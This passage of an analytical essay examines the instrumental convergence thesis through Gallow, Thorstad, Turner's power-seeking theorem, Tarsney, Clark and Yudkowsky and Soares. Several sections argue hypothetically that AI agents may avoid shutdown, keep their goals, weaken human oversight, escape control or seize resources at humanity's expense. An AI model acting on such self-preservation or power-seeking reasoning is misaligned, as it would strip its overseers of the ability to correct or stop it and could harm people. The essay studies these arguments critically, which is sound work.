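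The second bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She compares one world in which her desires change with the better of two in which they don't. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the world with changed desires is best a third of the time, so she keeps her desires with probability two-thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a stronger claim, that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

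The third bias is toward choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia can take a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one-in-five chance of being her favorite, so there is an 80 percent chance that she waits on the first day. Waiting has an opportunity cost, since she gives up that day's prize, but the delay doesn't make the later prizes less valuable to her.

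Gallow warns that this is different from a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can either stop and live or play a round of Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice each time she survives. With a limit of ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. If each plan is equally likely to be her favorite, she will probably play.

### What critics say about the model

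A reader of a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* suggested an agent that has a million turns to make small changes to the world, and can also use turns to improve its technology so that later changes are larger. The reader expected agents with most random goals to make such improvements early. Gallow replied that there would be two opposing biases, because more plans would begin with gaining power but the results of those plans would be less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

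The reader then objected that Gallow's result answers the wrong question, because it compares one complete plan with another. A plan to make a million small changes is equally likely to be better or worse than a plan to improve technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. But nearly all of the best plans could still begin with improving technology, which is what the reader took instrumental convergence to mean. The reader also proposed giving the agent as many possible actions after the improvement as before, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply.

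A smaller version of the reader's example shows how much Gallow's third condition matters. Suppose an agent can change a number 100 times, by 0.01 up or down each time, and cares only about the final value. It could instead use its first turn to improve its technology, so that each of the remaining 99 changes is 0.1. Without the improvement, it can reach 101 final values, all within 1 of where it started. With the improvement, it can reach 100 final values, up to 9.9 away.

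If the agent's liking for each value of the number is an independent random draw, it should improve its technology only about half the time, because it has about as many values to choose from either way. It should do so about 90 percent of the time if it instead wants the number to finish as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 of the start.

The opportunity cost matters too. If the improvement were just as powerful but took 95 turns instead of one, the agent could move the number by only 0.5 in the remaining five turns, so the improvement would not be worthwhile for any target.

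Other readers objected to the third condition, arguing that an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. This assumption seems mild, because almost any goal people discuss, from computing digits of pi to human welfare, makes similar results similarly good. Elsewhere in the discussion, Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and would like to hear of a better one. Another reader agreed with Gallow's conclusion but thought it was arbitrary to consider randomly selected goals, because only the distribution that training produces matters.

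### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad names the two claims that Gallow separates. "Goal realization" is the claim that things such as power would help many agents achieve their goals, and "goal pursuit" is the claim that many agents would probably pursue them. He adds "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that agents would pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if the agents succeeded.

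Opportunity cost directly affects goal pursuit, because an agent should use its resources instead of gathering more if it has too little time or its resources grow too slowly. Goal realization is unaffected, since it concerns only whether power would help an agent that already had it.

Opportunity cost also affects how much compute the agent acquires, and the effect depends on how many periods the agent has. At 20 percent growth per period, the 100-unit agent stops at about twice its original compute if it has ten periods, but at nearly 28 million times if it has 100. Both agents pursue compute, but only the one with 100 periods seems likely to want everyone else's.

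An AI that disempowers people incurs a further opportunity cost because it gives up whatever it could have had by leaving them in control. This includes human welfare, if the AI places some value on it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it might care at least modestly about the people who live in them. An AI could likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

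Thorstad argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish the catastrophic claim, on which arguments about human extinction depend. The most influential formal defense is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first contains one prize and the second contains three. The agent can choose one prize, which it will keep forever. We know that it values the four prizes at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but not which prize has which value. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values, its favorite prize is in the second room, so it should go there in three-quarters of cases.

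Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose one choice gives an agent all the options that another does, apart from a relabeling of the states it can reach, and perhaps more. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the values among the states favor the first choice as favor the second. Being shut down is like entering the room with one prize, because the agent stays in the same state forever. This suggests that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown.

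The theorem comes with a definition of power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it in words as a state's average value across a wide range of reward functions, where a reward function assigns a value to each state. The formula, as Thorstad gives it, is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is the weight on each period relative to the one before, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per period. In the example, an agent in the first room has a power of 2.5, the average value of a single prize. In the second room its power is 3.75, because it can take the best of three prizes.

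This measures the agent's power once it is in a room and leaves out what it loses by entering. Suppose entering the second room reduces the agent's reward by some amount, measured in the same units as the prizes.

| Toll for the second room | Share of the 24 assignments in which the agent enters it |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 25% |
| 3.5 | 0% |

The second room offers more power whatever the toll, but once the toll reaches 2.5 most agents should choose the first.

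The theorem includes opportunity cost in one sense, since an agent that enters one room gives up the prizes in the other. But it doesn't account for the time that gaining options usually takes. If the agent needs an extra period to reach the second room, the prizes there arrive later than the prize in the first. The second choice then no longer offers a relabeled copy of the first, and the theorem makes no prediction for an agent that discounts the future.

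Turner and colleagues also have results for agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents would lose nothing from a thousand-year delay. Turner and colleagues conjecture that an agent will tend to gather resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1, meaning that it hardly discounts the future. Agents this patient also lose the least by waiting.

Thorstad has a different objection. Suppose an agent can enter what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave, and that in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem favors entering it, so people could protect themselves by telling AI systems about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that the states were all much alike and ignore how many there were. But then we can't learn much from counting states about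 whether it would avoid shutdown either. Gallow's model has a similar weakness, since it also treats each outcome as unrelated to the rest.

### When agents can rank their options by power

Tarsney looks for a more general result. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals come from an unknown probability distribution. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of goals in advance, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

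He calls a goal strictly convergent if such an agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. In his simplest sense, power means having every lottery the alternative offers and some others. Power in this sense is strictly convergent because the agent can't do worse with the larger set, and for some goals it does better. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, power is absolutely convergent, because the agent can do better whatever it wants. Extra compute might have this effect by making the agent more likely to succeed at everything.

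The risk an agent should accept for this second kind of gain can vary widely with its goal. Suppose the agent now faces a 45 percent chance of outcome X, a 45 percent chance of Y and a 10 percent chance of Z. More power would let it move 10 percentage points from any outcome to any other, but a failed attempt would leave it with an outcome worth nothing to it. An agent that values X and Y equally and places no value on Z could raise its chance of a good outcome from 90 to 100 percent, so it should accept a risk of failure of up to 10 percent. An agent that values only Z could double its chance from 10 to 20 percent, so it should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Both agents would accept some risk to gain power, but we can't tell how much without knowing what they want.

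Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, so we may be unable to say which choice gives more power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of one third. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to one half, leaving each of the others with one sixth.

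| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the first kind of power, and one that is hard to please should choose the second. Either choice means giving up the other, so we can't know which has the higher opportunity cost without knowing something about the agent's goal. Tarsney uses such a case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power reliably predicts which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

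That result supports Gallow's point about opportunity costs when an agent has to trade one kind of power for another. An AI might face such a trade if it had to choose between a regulator's trust and control of a factory. But an AI can easily rank 120 chips above 100 identical ones, and the only uncertainty is what it would have to give up to get the extra 20.

Tarsney and Gallow also reach different conclusions about survival, because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney reasons that a surviving agent can always do nothing, which would have roughly the same result as being destroyed, so survival only adds to its options. Gallow allows that the agent might care about how a result comes about. It could prefer being destroyed to surviving and doing nothing, just as it could prefer to keep calculating pi rather than pause to seize more resources. We can't rule out such preferences if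 we know nothing about the agent's desires, but they are much less plausible if we know it cares only about how many digits it calculates.

### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney's results predict more about agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation could be better than having absolute power for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

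Even an agent that could gain absolute power has to weigh it against its best alternative, as in Carlsmith's framework. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and its alternative 0.99, it should seek absolute power only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. The gain from absolute power is easier to predict because we know the agent could have nothing better, but the opportunity cost still depends on how well the agent could do without it.

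Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's. Nobody in such a world can hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is very risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power. If it could dislike this to any degree, power would no longer be absolutely convergent, though an agent whose preferences we don't know might be just as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it.

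### The cost of human oversight

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow by pointing to a risk that applies to nearly every goal. As long as people can shut an AI down or change its goal, they might prevent it from achieving its current one. If an AI needs ten years to finish a project and there is a 5 percent chance each year that people will cancel it, its chance of finishing is about 60 percent, whatever the project is. Clark argues that an AI would therefore be better off, other things equal, if people were less likely to intervene. The argument doesn't assume that goals are chosen at random, so it avoids the dispute about Gallow's distribution.

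The case for instrumental convergence does need other assumptions. The AI has to treat its goal as settled and believe that human correction has no value for it. An AI that was unsure what it should want might welcome being overruled. The argument also applies differently to goals that depend on the welfare of the people who can overrule the AI.

Clark accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behavior. If weakening oversight would take more effort than it was worth, the AI would have a reason to regret the veto but not to act against it. In the ten-year project, for example, an AI that had to spend nine years escaping oversight would have only one year left for its work.

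The risk of shutdown acts like a discount rate in the 100-unit model, so it could give the same agent more reason to weaken oversight and less reason to accumulate chips.

### What defenders of the thesis expect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book about the dangers of superintelligence, still defend a strong form of the thesis. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's companion site If Anyone Builds It, compares instrumental goals to refueling a car. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them sometimes need to stop for fuel.

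The comparison works best for long journeys. A driver with half a tank and three miles to go has no reason to stop for fuel, even though fuel is useful to every driver. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a superintelligence to be on a very long journey, because it would have a huge number of strange preferences, some open-ended, and would want the resources of other stars to satisfy them. It would also be able to develop technology much faster than people can, so it would give up less time to get those resources.

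This is close to the case in which the content of the goal makes no difference. An AI with many preferences is also more likely to meet the condition about scalable goals, because a single open-ended preference could keep more resources useful after the AI had satisfied all the others. If the AI cares about the distant future and faces little resistance, the opportunity cost of gathering resources would probably be small compared with the gain.

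If Anyone Builds It also describes a reason for the AI to hurry. People might build a rival superintelligence, and the first would then have to share the universe's resources with it or might not survive. An AI in that position might act before it was ready. Waiting would have a high opportunity cost, but so would spending years gathering resources before dealing with the threat.

The claim that most goals "can be better-achieved with more resources" is still only a claim about goal realization. To reach catastrophic pursuit, If Anyone Builds It relies on further claims about the AI's abilities and what it would want. It says that none of the AI's preferences would be best satisfied by today's people being happy, alive and free. It allows that an AI could care deeply about people, but doesn't expect this if companies race to build superintelligence. Instrumental convergence can't settle whether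 training would produce such an AI.
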